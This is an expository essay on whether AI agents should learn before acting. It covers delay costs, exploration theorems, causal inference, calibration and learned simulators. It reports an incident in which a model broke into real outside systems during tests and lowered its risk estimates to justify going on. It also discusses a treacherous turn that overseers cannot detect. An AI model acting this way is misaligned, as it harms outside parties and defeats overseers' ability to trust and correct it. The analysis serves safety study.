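The simplest harm from delay is the damage that an earlier action would have prevented. In the chemical plant described earlier, the fault did one unit of damage a day, and a hasty repair carried an expected loss of 10 units from a possible explosion. Even perfect information could prevent no more than those 10 units of expected loss, so a study that lasts more than ten days allows more damage, on average, than it prevents.

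An agent's knowledge also goes out of date while it waits. Suppose an agent is mapping a company's network before changing anything, and each machine has a 3% chance of being reconfigured each week. After six months, only about 45% of the machines it examined in the first week will still match its notes. If it instead checks a tenth of the machines each week in rotation, its notes will be right for about 88% of them after ten weeks. Waiting longer won't raise that share, because old entries go out of date as fast as the agent can replace them, so an agent that must reach 95% before acting would never start.

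*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a similar paralysis in robots, called the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, even though a usable path typically exists.

A robot moving through a crowd can freeze because the further ahead it predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until these areas block every path. Researchers tried to solve this by predicting each pedestrian's movement more precisely. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, found that even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly could freeze if people were walking shoulder to shoulder, because it would see no gap. People get through crowds because others make room for them, and the robots' planning software did not account for this.

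Trautman tested robot planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall at busy times. At close to one person per square meter, a planner that expected people to cooperate did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its caution could be dangerous because a robot that expects nobody to make way may swerve sharply to avoid people, and one robot hit a wall while trying to get out of their way.

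*Beyond Omakase* (2025), which studies guide robots for blind people, still calls freezing an ongoing challenge. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal simulated a robot crossing a space three meters square among 11 to 21 pedestrians. Even when given everyone's true position and speed, a standard planner froze more often as the crowd grew, and the share of trips it finished without a collision fell from 95.2% to 74.8%. A policy trained in simulated crowds of 11 to 16 people finished 86.4% of its trips without a collision in a crowd of 21, and stood still less than 1% of the time. The simulated pedestrians followed programmed rules, so real crowds might be harder.

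The standard planner already had data on where everyone was and how they were moving, so more information would not have kept it from freezing. It froze because no available move met its definition of safe. A learn-first agent could get stuck in the same way if it had to keep learning until it found an action that could not go wrong. It might also never learn that people would make room for it, if they do so only when it starts to move.

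### Competitors and overseers

A careful developer may lose its chance to act if others do not wait. *New year, new research agenda post*, an essay on how AI could learn human values, raises this problem and proposes an AI that takes obviously good actions quickly and continues to learn about people. That way, safe AI would not have to be perfect before it acts while unsafe AI goes ahead.

Suppose a careful laboratory could launch a powerful system now with a 5% risk of catastrophe, or study it for another year and reduce the risk to 1%. A rival's system would carry a 20% risk, and whichever system launches first determines the outcome. If there is a 30% chance that the rival will launch during the year, waiting carries a total risk of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%, which is higher than the 5% risk of launching now. Waiting is safer only if the chance that the rival launches first is below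 about 21%.

Rivals may also be willing to take larger risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* estimates that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. The effect of a delay also depends on the pace of progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, says that a laboratory that starts a year behind stays about a year behind when progress is steady. If progress accelerates sharply because AI is improving AI, the leader could end up the equivalent of many years ahead, so a short delay could decide the race. Laboratories therefore have a reason to seek an agreement to wait together, since the 21% limit does not apply if the rival also stops. Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence,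 AI far more capable than any human.

Waiting can also make it harder for people to learn whether an agent is hostile. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with harmful goals cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. An agent waiting until it understands the world and an agent waiting for an advantage would both sit still and gather information. If overseers think there is a 10% chance that an agent is hostile, and a year of inactivity is equally likely from either kind, then observing that year should leave their estimate at 10%.

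Overseers can learn more about an agent from its record on small, supervised tasks than from watching it study. Suppose a badly designed agent would visibly misbehave in 5% of its tasks and a good one never would. After 50 tasks without trouble, a 10% suspicion that the agent is badly designed should fall to less than 1%. But an agent planning a treacherous turn would also do all 50 tasks well, so the record would not be evidence against that possibility. Waiting therefore deprives overseers of evidence about an agent's carelessness and poor judgment, but patient deception would be hard to detect whether the agent waits or acts. Overseers could still examine what a waiting agent chooses to study. An unusual interest in its own security controls, for instance, might be a warning sign.

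### How long a delay can be worth

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the strongest claim for patience, about the development of technology as a whole. It first estimates what delay would lose. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

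Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Delay loses only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and ten million years is 1% of a billion, so he calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

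The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that creating a happy person counts as much as saving one. It also assumes that good things in the distant future matter about as much as good things today. Bostrom thinks his conclusion would still hold with some discounting of the future, but it would fail at a constant rate of 3% a year. At that rate, if the risk was already low, one percentage point of added safety would justify a delay of only about four months.

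The delay itself must also reduce the risk, and it must not add other risks. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from causes that the new technology would remove, waiting ten years would cancel a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. Waiting millions of years would make sense only if the world were already almost perfectly safe.

Bostrom notes that speed matters more on a "person-affecting" view, which counts only benefits to people who exist now or will exist anyway. He develops that view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure aging. If people can expect another 40 years of life without it and 1,400 with it, launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below about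 97%. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. If safety research is reducing the risk, a delay may be better than either. On the same assumptions, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year would justify a wait of about nine years. By then the risk would be about 19%, and another year of research would reduce it by about two percentage points, too little to make up for the people who would die of other causes during that year. The best delay is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and usually also if progress is very slow, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

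Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic on LessWrong objected that the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. The reply was that the paper explores one moral view, which may not be the right one overall. The gap between ten million years and nine years comes largely from that choice of view. Someone who gives weight to future generations should accept a much longer delay than the 2026 model recommends, if the delay makes people safer.

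Bostrom's 2026 paper also replaces a fixed launch date with a stopping rule. In this version, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system again each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they still improve the expected outcome. Bostrom points out that they help only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision based on the results.

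## Can an AI learn what is dangerous without acting?

An agent can test a software update before installing it, and the test is useful because harmful and harmless updates tend to give different results. Some dangers can't be tested for this way, because a safe action and a disastrous one may differ only in what happens when somebody takes them. An agent that only watches and waits will never learn which of these actions is safe without help from someone who already knows.

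### Two untried actions

Plaut and colleagues describe the simplest case, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has observed indicates which is which.

No algorithm can guarantee a good result. Suppose two worlds are identical except that the left-hand action leads to Heaven in the first and the right-hand action does in the second. The agent sees the same things in both worlds until it acts, so it must choose the left-hand action with the same probability in both. If that probability is 0.7, the agent reaches Heaven 70% of the time in the first world but only 30% in the second. The best chance it can guarantee is 50%, by tossing a coin, which leaves a 50% chance that it ends up in Hell permanently.

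Waiting does not help, because the agent would see the same things in either world while it waits, and its posterior stays at 0.5. If waiting has any downside, the agent should toss the coin at once. An agent that may refuse both actions can avoid Hell, but it also gives up Heaven, and its regret grows for as long as it refuses.

A chemical plant might have two unlabeled valves, one that relieves pressure and one that releases toxic gas. If nobody touches either valve, a year of pressure readings will not show which is which.

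Proving that a learning agent will do well therefore requires a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the usual assumptions into three kinds: the agent can recover from every error, it knows something about the dangers beforehand, or it can get help. Researchers sometimes make the first kind implicitly, by comparing an agent only with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in Hell succeeds by that standard, because no other action would get it out.

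### An agent that must try everything

Even this lenient standard is dangerous to pursue. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents guaranteed to become optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, meaning that their expected future reward approaches the most any policy could earn from the same position. They prove that such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1.

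An agent is "incapacitated" in this sense if it can no longer do anything that would risk its own destruction. Such an agent could do very little, even though its condition may sound safe. A person can be killed by a pen, a car or a flight of stairs, and the agent would have no access to anything of that kind.

The theorem needs one assumption about the real environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven". Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards. No Heaven means this value never gets arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward often, but it cannot count on receiving nearly the maximum from some point onward.

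The first step of the proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it opens a door five times and then never again, although it keeps passing the door. Consider a second environment that matches the real one except that opening the door a sixth time brings the maximum reward forever. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too. But the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes it from the real one, so it leaves the door shut there as well. It then keeps earning less than the maximum when one more try would have earned the maximum forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number of tries and any finite sequence of actions.

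For the second step, suppose some sequence of actions has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, and the opportunity to take it keeps coming up. The agent will take it repeatedly, so its probability of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

An agent can avoid this result if it has a weaker guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs about all computable environments, may decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 0 forever or 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Trying the second action early is worthwhile. But if it still gives nothing at step 100, the probability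 that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%, and the agent does best to take the first action from then on. This could mean missing higher rewards later, but the agent has little reason to expect them.

As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't try it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. The researchers' agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run. In a simulated grid with traps, Mentee collected more reward than three agents with the stronger guarantee, which explored until they fell into a trap.

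The theorem describes what happens over unlimited time and gives no estimate of how soon it happens. It also does not apply to an agent that experiments for a month and then stops, since that agent has given up the guarantee. But it does mean designers can't safely tell a learn-first agent to keep experimenting until it has ruled out every chance of something better, because in a world with traps, the agent would eventually enter one.

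### Committing and abstaining

Sarah Liaw and Plaut give the agent a safe alternative in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has, which could lose any amount. The agent sees only the reward of the choice it made, so when it abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

The model represents each input as a point in space. The situations the policy was built for are at the origin, where committing earns a positive reward, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Liaw and Plaut also assume that the reward for committing changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance, which is called a Lipschitz condition. If *L* is 1, committing at a distance of 3 must lose less than 3. This condition lets the agent judge situations it has never tried.

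Their first theorem shows that the agent needs caution. Let the reward for committing be 1 − *L*‖*x*‖, where ‖*x*‖ is the distance of input *x* from the origin, and suppose that extreme inputs are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Abstaining would earn 0, so for an agent that always commits in the first round:

expected regret ≥ *L* × E[‖*x*‖] − 1 = ∞

With small changes, the proof also covers an agent that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then commits regardless of the input. This version is the most relevant to a learn-first agent. Committing in round 101 is as dangerous as committing in round 1, because the agent learns nothing about committing by abstaining for 100 rounds.

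The second theorem shows that caution sometimes cannot keep regret low. Suppose there are *T* rounds and every input lies at distance *T*. Committing might always earn 1, or it might earn 1 − *LT*. With 1,000 rounds and *L* equal to 1, an agent that never commits misses 1,000 units of reward in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, any agent's expected regret is at least about 500. Regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average per round never shrinks toward zero. This resembles the Heaven or Hell problem with the option of refusing both actions.

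An agent can do better when some inputs are closer to the origin. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball around the origin with a radius of ln *T*, the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until the average reward there is below zero even after adding a margin for noise and for variation within the cube. The agent therefore still learns by making mistakes, but each one inside the ball does limited harm. For 500,000 rounds the radius is about 13, so if *L* is 1, a single mistake there loses around 13 at most, which is small compared with what the agent can gain over all the rounds.

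In *n* dimensions, the algorithm's expected regret grows no faster than this expression, apart from constant factors:

*T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) × (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* × P(‖*x*‖ ≥ ln *T*)

The first term comes from learning inside the ball and the second from abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret per round goes to zero.

It can go to zero extremely slowly, though. Ignoring the logarithms, halving the first term's average per round takes 8 times as many rounds when one number describes each input, 4,096 times as many when ten numbers do, and about 5 × 10³⁰ times as many when 100 do. A small photograph contains thousands of numbers. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their bound is most meaningful in low dimensions, and they ran their simulations in one dimension. The cautious algorithm did well in all four of their settings, while a standard exploring algorithm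 did well in three and failed badly in the fourth, where extreme inputs were common and disastrous.

The smoothness assumption is also strong. On many computers, one misplaced space can turn a command that deletes a folder into one that deletes the whole disk, so nearly identical inputs can have very different results. The algorithm must also know *L* in advance, and an agent that has never acted could only get that number from someone else.

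### Watching other people act

A learn-first agent might avoid these problems by watching others take the actions it is not allowed to take. But records of what people did are often a poor guide to what would happen if the agent did the same.

Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes questions about seeing, doing and imagining. He writes that no amount of passive observation alone can answer questions about interventions. For example, sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but they cannot by themselves show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers would react to the change.

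Suppose an agent studies the records of 1,000 servers to find out whether restarting a server makes it more likely to crash. Engineers had mostly restarted the overloaded servers.

| | Restarted | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 40 of 160 crashed (25%) | 20 of 40 crashed (50%) |
| Normal load | 2 of 40 crashed (5%) | 76 of 760 crashed (10%) |
| All servers | 42 of 200 crashed (21%) | 96 of 800 crashed (12%) |

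Restarting a server halved its risk of crashing at either level of load. The restarted servers crashed more often overall, which makes restarting look harmful, but only because the engineers chose servers that were already having problems.

Pearl's methods can correct for this. He writes do(restart) for the act of restarting a server, as opposed to merely seeing that somebody restarted it. If load is the only thing that affects both the engineers' choices and the crashes, then:

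P(crash | do(restart)) = Σ P(crash | restart, load) × P(load)

The sum runs over the two levels of load. Since 20% of the servers were overloaded, restarting every server would give a crash rate of 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%, and leaving them alone would give 18%. The agent can therefore learn the effect of an action without taking it, but only if the records include the load and nothing else influenced both the choices and the crashes. Pearl notes that the data in a case like this can neither confirm nor refute the second condition. If the engineers also based their choices on whether they heard a faulty fan, and nobody recorded it, the answer could be wrong however many servers the agent studied.

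The same problem affects AI systems that learn by imitating people. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a system that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver's view of the road and dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost perfectly. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. An otherwise identical system that cannot see the dashboard drives well.

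De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which more information made a driving system worse, and tests on recorded data would not have revealed the problem. In a realistic driving game, one system saw the car's recent path and another did not. The first was better at predicting what the human driver would do, but when the two systems drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4. Their remedy is to find out which inputs cause the human expert's actions, either by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the system drive and seeing how well it does. An agent that learns before acting could use only the first method.

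Seven years later, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They point out that researchers have found a separate fix for each known case, but nobody has shown that any of these fixes works in another case. The only general remedy they mention is to keep asking the expert, which is expensive.

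Watching can still teach an agent how to find things out. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) trained agents purely by imitating experts who ran experiments. The agents could then discover causal links that had never appeared in their training data, but only by running experiments of their own after training.

### What behavior leaves open about values

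An agent also has to learn which outcomes people would consider harmful, and causal confusion can interfere with this too. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which systems learned people's preferences from their choices between pairs of behaviors. Even with many comparisons, the systems could rely on features that merely accompanied what people liked.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) found a deeper difficulty. They assume the agent already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing, and ask whether it can work out what the person wants.

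Suppose a man eats a biscuit every afternoon. He may like biscuits and choose sensibly, not care about them and eat them out of habit, or hate them and consistently choose whatever he likes least. His behavior would be the same in all three cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function *R*, which measures what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An agent observing the person sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*). For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so the agent can't rule out any reward function. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behavior.

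Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, which is the usual response and the one Hibbard's first-stage agent uses, does not work. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behavior unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so a program that describes a person who wants *R* is about as simple as one that describes a person who wants the opposite and always chooses badly. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the true one, because the true one has to include every human bias in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

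To get further, the agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share many of these, since they often agree about one another's wants and errors. Hibbard's design also relies on one such assumption, that people's ratings of possible futures reflect what they value. This is sensible, but the experiments with swapped photographs show that it can fail, and an agent could not discover from behavior alone how often it does.

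### Learning about dangers secondhand

Most people learned that cyanide is deadly without tasting it. Similarly, a trustworthy label on each valve would solve the problem at the chemical plant. The Heaven or Hell argument applies only to an agent without such evidence, but a language model trained on accident reports, safety manuals and medical textbooks has a great deal of it.

Cohen and colleagues compare this with bringing up a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child might break an arm but not a neck. Meanwhile, the child should learn enough to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. But their theorem still applies to an agent that has received good warnings if it is to become optimal in every possible environment, because the warnings are false in some of those environments and the agent would have to check.

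People can also judge dangers that nobody has encountered. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a Google DeepMind method in which people evaluate imagined behavior before the agent acts. In earlier methods, people rated what an agent had already done, so the agent had to enter a dangerous state before anyone could tell it to stay out.

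ReQueST starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions, trained on random movements or on safe demonstrations by an expert. It uses this model to invent four kinds of behavior:

- behavior whose rating it is most unsure about
- behavior that it expects people to rate highly, which exposes cases where it is wrongly optimistic
- behavior that it expects people to rate badly, which helps it learn about unsafe states
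- behavior unlike anything it has shown before

A person rates each step, and a neural network learns to predict the ratings. Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, an agent uses them to plan its actions in the real environment.

In one test, the agent had to cross a flat area with a goal and a trap. It started near one corner during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, in the final test. Agents trained with the older methods had reached the goal in training without ever discovering the trap, and they crashed in roughly 70% to 90% of the final tests. ReQueST's crash rate fell from about 90% to nearly zero as the number of questions increased. It also did better than the older methods in a simple car-racing game.

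These results are encouraging for learn-first agents, but the tests were easy because computer programs stood in for the human raters and the environments followed simple rules. ReQueST can show a person a trap only if its model of the environment can generate one. The person must also recognize the danger in the generated example, which may be hard if the agent proposes a new chemical process or a change to a power grid.

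### When the simulator is wrong

Learned simulators have become much more capable since 2019. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that comes close to the learn-first ideal. It first learned how the game Minecraft works from recorded video, a small amount of which included the player's actions. It then practiced inside its own simulation of the game. Dreamer 4 became the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practicing in the real game. Hafner and colleagues chose this challenge partly because letting a half-trained robot practice in the real world is often unsafe.

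Simulators can also reveal dangers before a robot encounters them. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to predict what a robot would do in risky scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it followed an instruction to close a laptop even though a pair of scissors was in the way. The researchers then set up the scenes with real props and observed the same unsafe behavior. For language-model agents, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports a case in which training on 1,000 simulated task records worked as well as training on 1,000 real ones.

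A simulator is most likely to be wrong about things missing from its data, and data collected by careful people contains few disasters. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published system that teaches a four-legged robot to walk inside a learned simulation. The released recording covers 200 seconds of walking, with no falls. Singh used this recording to train new simulators, trained walking policies inside them, and tested the policies in a separate physics model. Every simulator trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall over or stand still.

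Better predictions did not reliably fix this. Singh also made 18 copies of the original developers' simulator and trained them further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's movements more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. The audit covered one robot on flat ground and used no real hardware, so other systems may do better. It still shows that an agent can get better at prediction, the obvious measure of how much it has learned, without becoming more ready to act.

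An agent in training looks for whatever earns a high score. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) explains that a policy trained inside a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors, including high scores for physically impossible movements. An error that hardly matters when the simulator predicts ordinary behavior can therefore matter a great deal when an agent searches for the best behavior. More practice in the same simulator may make the problem worse.

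Some simulators can generate failures that were rare in their training data. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes Prophet, a pretrained simulator whose developers adapted it to a set of robot tasks using only successful demonstrations. It still produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stopped short of its target. Its pretraining may explain the difference from Singh's simulators, which learned from a few minutes of walking. But *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven simulators and found substantial gaps in how well they reproduced the way robot policies fail, the stage at which they fail, and the conditions under which they fail, all of which a safety tester would want to know.

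Singh did find one promising check. Taking a policy that was already known to walk and running it in each simulator gave a good indication of which simulators would produce working policies. This check requires a policy that already solves the task, so it could not help an agent preparing to do something for the first time.

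## How can an AI tell that it knows enough?

In the examples so far, the agent applied its own stopping rule. This is the weak point of learning first, because the agent estimates the risk using the same model that may be inadequate. If that model leaves out something important, the omission distorts both the agent's predictions and its estimate of how far to trust them. The rule also favors overconfidence, because an agent that underestimates its uncertainty stops studying and acts sooner than one that judges it correctly.

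### Certain of something false

An agent can be uncertain in two ways. It may not know which of its hypotheses is true, as when the agent tidying a server could not tell a live database from scratch space. It has a probability for each hypothesis, and another look may show which is true. Alternatively, all of its hypotheses may be false, which statisticians call misspecification. For example, the folder might hold files that a court has ordered the company to keep, a possibility the agent never listed. The agent's probabilities leave out this second kind of uncertainty because they already sum to 1 over the hypotheses it listed.

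More evidence can then make the agent surer of something false. Suppose a backup program fails in 3% of its runs, but the agent considers only two possibilities, a failure rate of 1% and one of 10%, and starts with even odds. It watches 1,000 runs, and 30 of them fail. The record favors the lower rate by a factor of:

(0.01 / 0.10)³⁰ × (0.99 / 0.90)⁹⁷⁰ ≈ 14 billion

The agent is practically certain that the rate is 1%, a third of the true figure, and another 1,000 runs would probably make it more certain. Under fairly general conditions, Bayesian updating converges on whichever listed hypothesis best predicts the evidence, even if all of them are false.

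Unlike some mistakes, this one shows up in the evidence. At a failure rate of 1%, the agent should have seen about ten failures, and the chance of seeing 30 or more is below one in a million. If the agent checks its preferred hypothesis against the record, and not just against the rival hypothesis, it will learn that something is missing, but not what it is.

### A blind spot in the tests

In the earlier example, an agent tests a software update before installing it. The update has a 0.05 probability of being harmful. Installing a harmful update loses 1,000, installing a harmless one gains 10, and each test is right 90% of the time. But in 40% of harmful cases, every test behaves as it would on a harmless update. For instance, the update might do damage only on the last day of the year, which the tests never simulate.

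An agent that doesn't know about this blind spot calculates the risk after two "safe" readings as:

0.05 × 0.1² / (0.05 × 0.1² + 0.95 × 0.9²) ≈ 0.065%

It therefore expects to gain about 9.3 by installing the update. The correct calculation divides the harmful 5% into 3% that the tests can detect and 2% that they can't:

(0.03 × 0.1² + 0.02 × 0.9²) / (0.03 × 0.1² + 0.02 × 0.9² + 0.95 × 0.9²) ≈ 2.1%

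At that risk, installing the update loses about 11.2 on average.

| "Safe" readings in a row | Risk the agent calculates | True risk | Result the agent expects | True expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | −40.5 | −40.5 |
| 1 | 0.58% | 2.4% | +4.1 | −14.2 |
| 2 | 0.065% | 2.1% | +9.3 | −11.2 |
| 4 | 0.0008% | 2.06% | +10.0 | −10.8 |

The first test is useful because it catches most of the detectable faults. After that, each "safe" reading divides the agent's estimate of the risk by about nine but hardly changes the true risk, which cannot fall below 0.02 / 0.97, or about 2.06%. Installing is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 1%, so no number of these tests could justify it. Yet the earlier stopping rule required only two "safe" readings for a loss of 1,000.

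The agent could avoid the mistake without being sure that the blind spot exists. If it thought there was an even chance of a blind spot, it would refuse to install the update however many "safe" readings it saw. If it thought the chance was one in ten, it would install the update after two "safe" readings. It has little basis for choosing between these estimates, because the tests give nearly the same pattern of readings whether or not the blind spot exists.

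### Do language models know what they don't know?

A well-calibrated agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which gives people more reason to trust the numbers in its stopping rule. One rough test is whether a language model guesses when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark for this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

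Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

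A model with a high rate may still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, the best result of any model, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly. But based on the published scores, Fable 5.2 got about 12% of all the questions wrong and Carbon only about 5%. A model that knows more is evidently not always better at recognizing what it doesn't know. A model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer nearly every question, and the benchmark covers facts, not the risks of an action.

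Ding and colleagues measured calibration more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer questions about little-known subjects and state how confident it was. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 61.8 percentage points. The model got only 22.6% of such questions right from memory, so its stated confidence probably averaged about 84%.

The researchers corrected these figures using questions whose answers they knew. For example, if the model is right in 25% of the cases where its figure is 90%, the correction replaces 90% with 25%. This reduced the gap to 0.029. They think a model could hardly learn to make this correction through ordinary reward-based training, which is more likely to teach it particular facts.

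The correction matters when the model must choose whether to answer from memory or look something up. In the test, looking things up raised accuracy to 57.8% but reduced the reward for a correct answer. If looking something up halves the reward, a looked-up answer earns 0.5 × 0.578 = 0.289 of the full reward on average. The model should then answer from memory only when its chance of being right is above 28.9%. A model that relied on its uncorrected estimate of 84% would rarely look anything up.

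Calibrate-Then-Act gives the model the corrected estimates and lets it reason about what to do next. On these questions it raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. In the coding task with unknown file formats, agents trained without such estimates always ran a test before their first attempt, however large the penalty for testing. Agents trained with the estimates adapted to the penalty, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

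The estimates helped far more in the Pandora's Box game, where the model must decide when to stop checking boxes:

| | Without step-by-step reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Not told each box's probability | 11% of games played optimally | 23% |
| Told each box's probability | 20% | 94% |

The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of reasoning, since nobody could reliably find the best policy without the probabilities. But it shows that a model can reason well about when to stop and still stop at the wrong time because its estimates are poor.

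There is little sign that longer reasoning improves the estimates themselves. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort, so it guessed more readily when it reasoned for longer. Other models may behave differently. Retrieval clearly improves accuracy, but Qwen3-8B was still wrong on 42% of the questions when it looked everything up. An agent that became certain of an answer just because it had looked it up would often be wrong.

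Even good calibration may be too coarse for dangerous decisions. In the update example, the agent's calculated risk was only about two percentage points from the true risk, but that difference determined whether installing was worthwhile or a serious mistake. After correction, Qwen3-8B's estimates were still off by 2.9 points on average. The correction also requires similar questions with known answers, which nobody has for a situation that has never come up before.

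### Explaining the evidence away

A model may also have the right hypothesis available and dismiss the evidence for it. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. They therefore started with a false belief and received a great deal of evidence against it.

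The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labeled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question of whether it was real in 27%.

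The model did sometimes consider the truth. It once wrote that a website's defenses looked like those of the real internet, but one step later it decided that they were probably simulated too. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

Gathering more evidence did not correct the belief. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on a plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. By the middle of the run it almost never did, although the rate rose back to around 30% near the end.

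The model also adjusted its estimates to suit its decision. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. In 56% of such exchanges the model switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. A limit on acceptable risk offers little protection if the agent can meet it by lowering its estimate of the risk.

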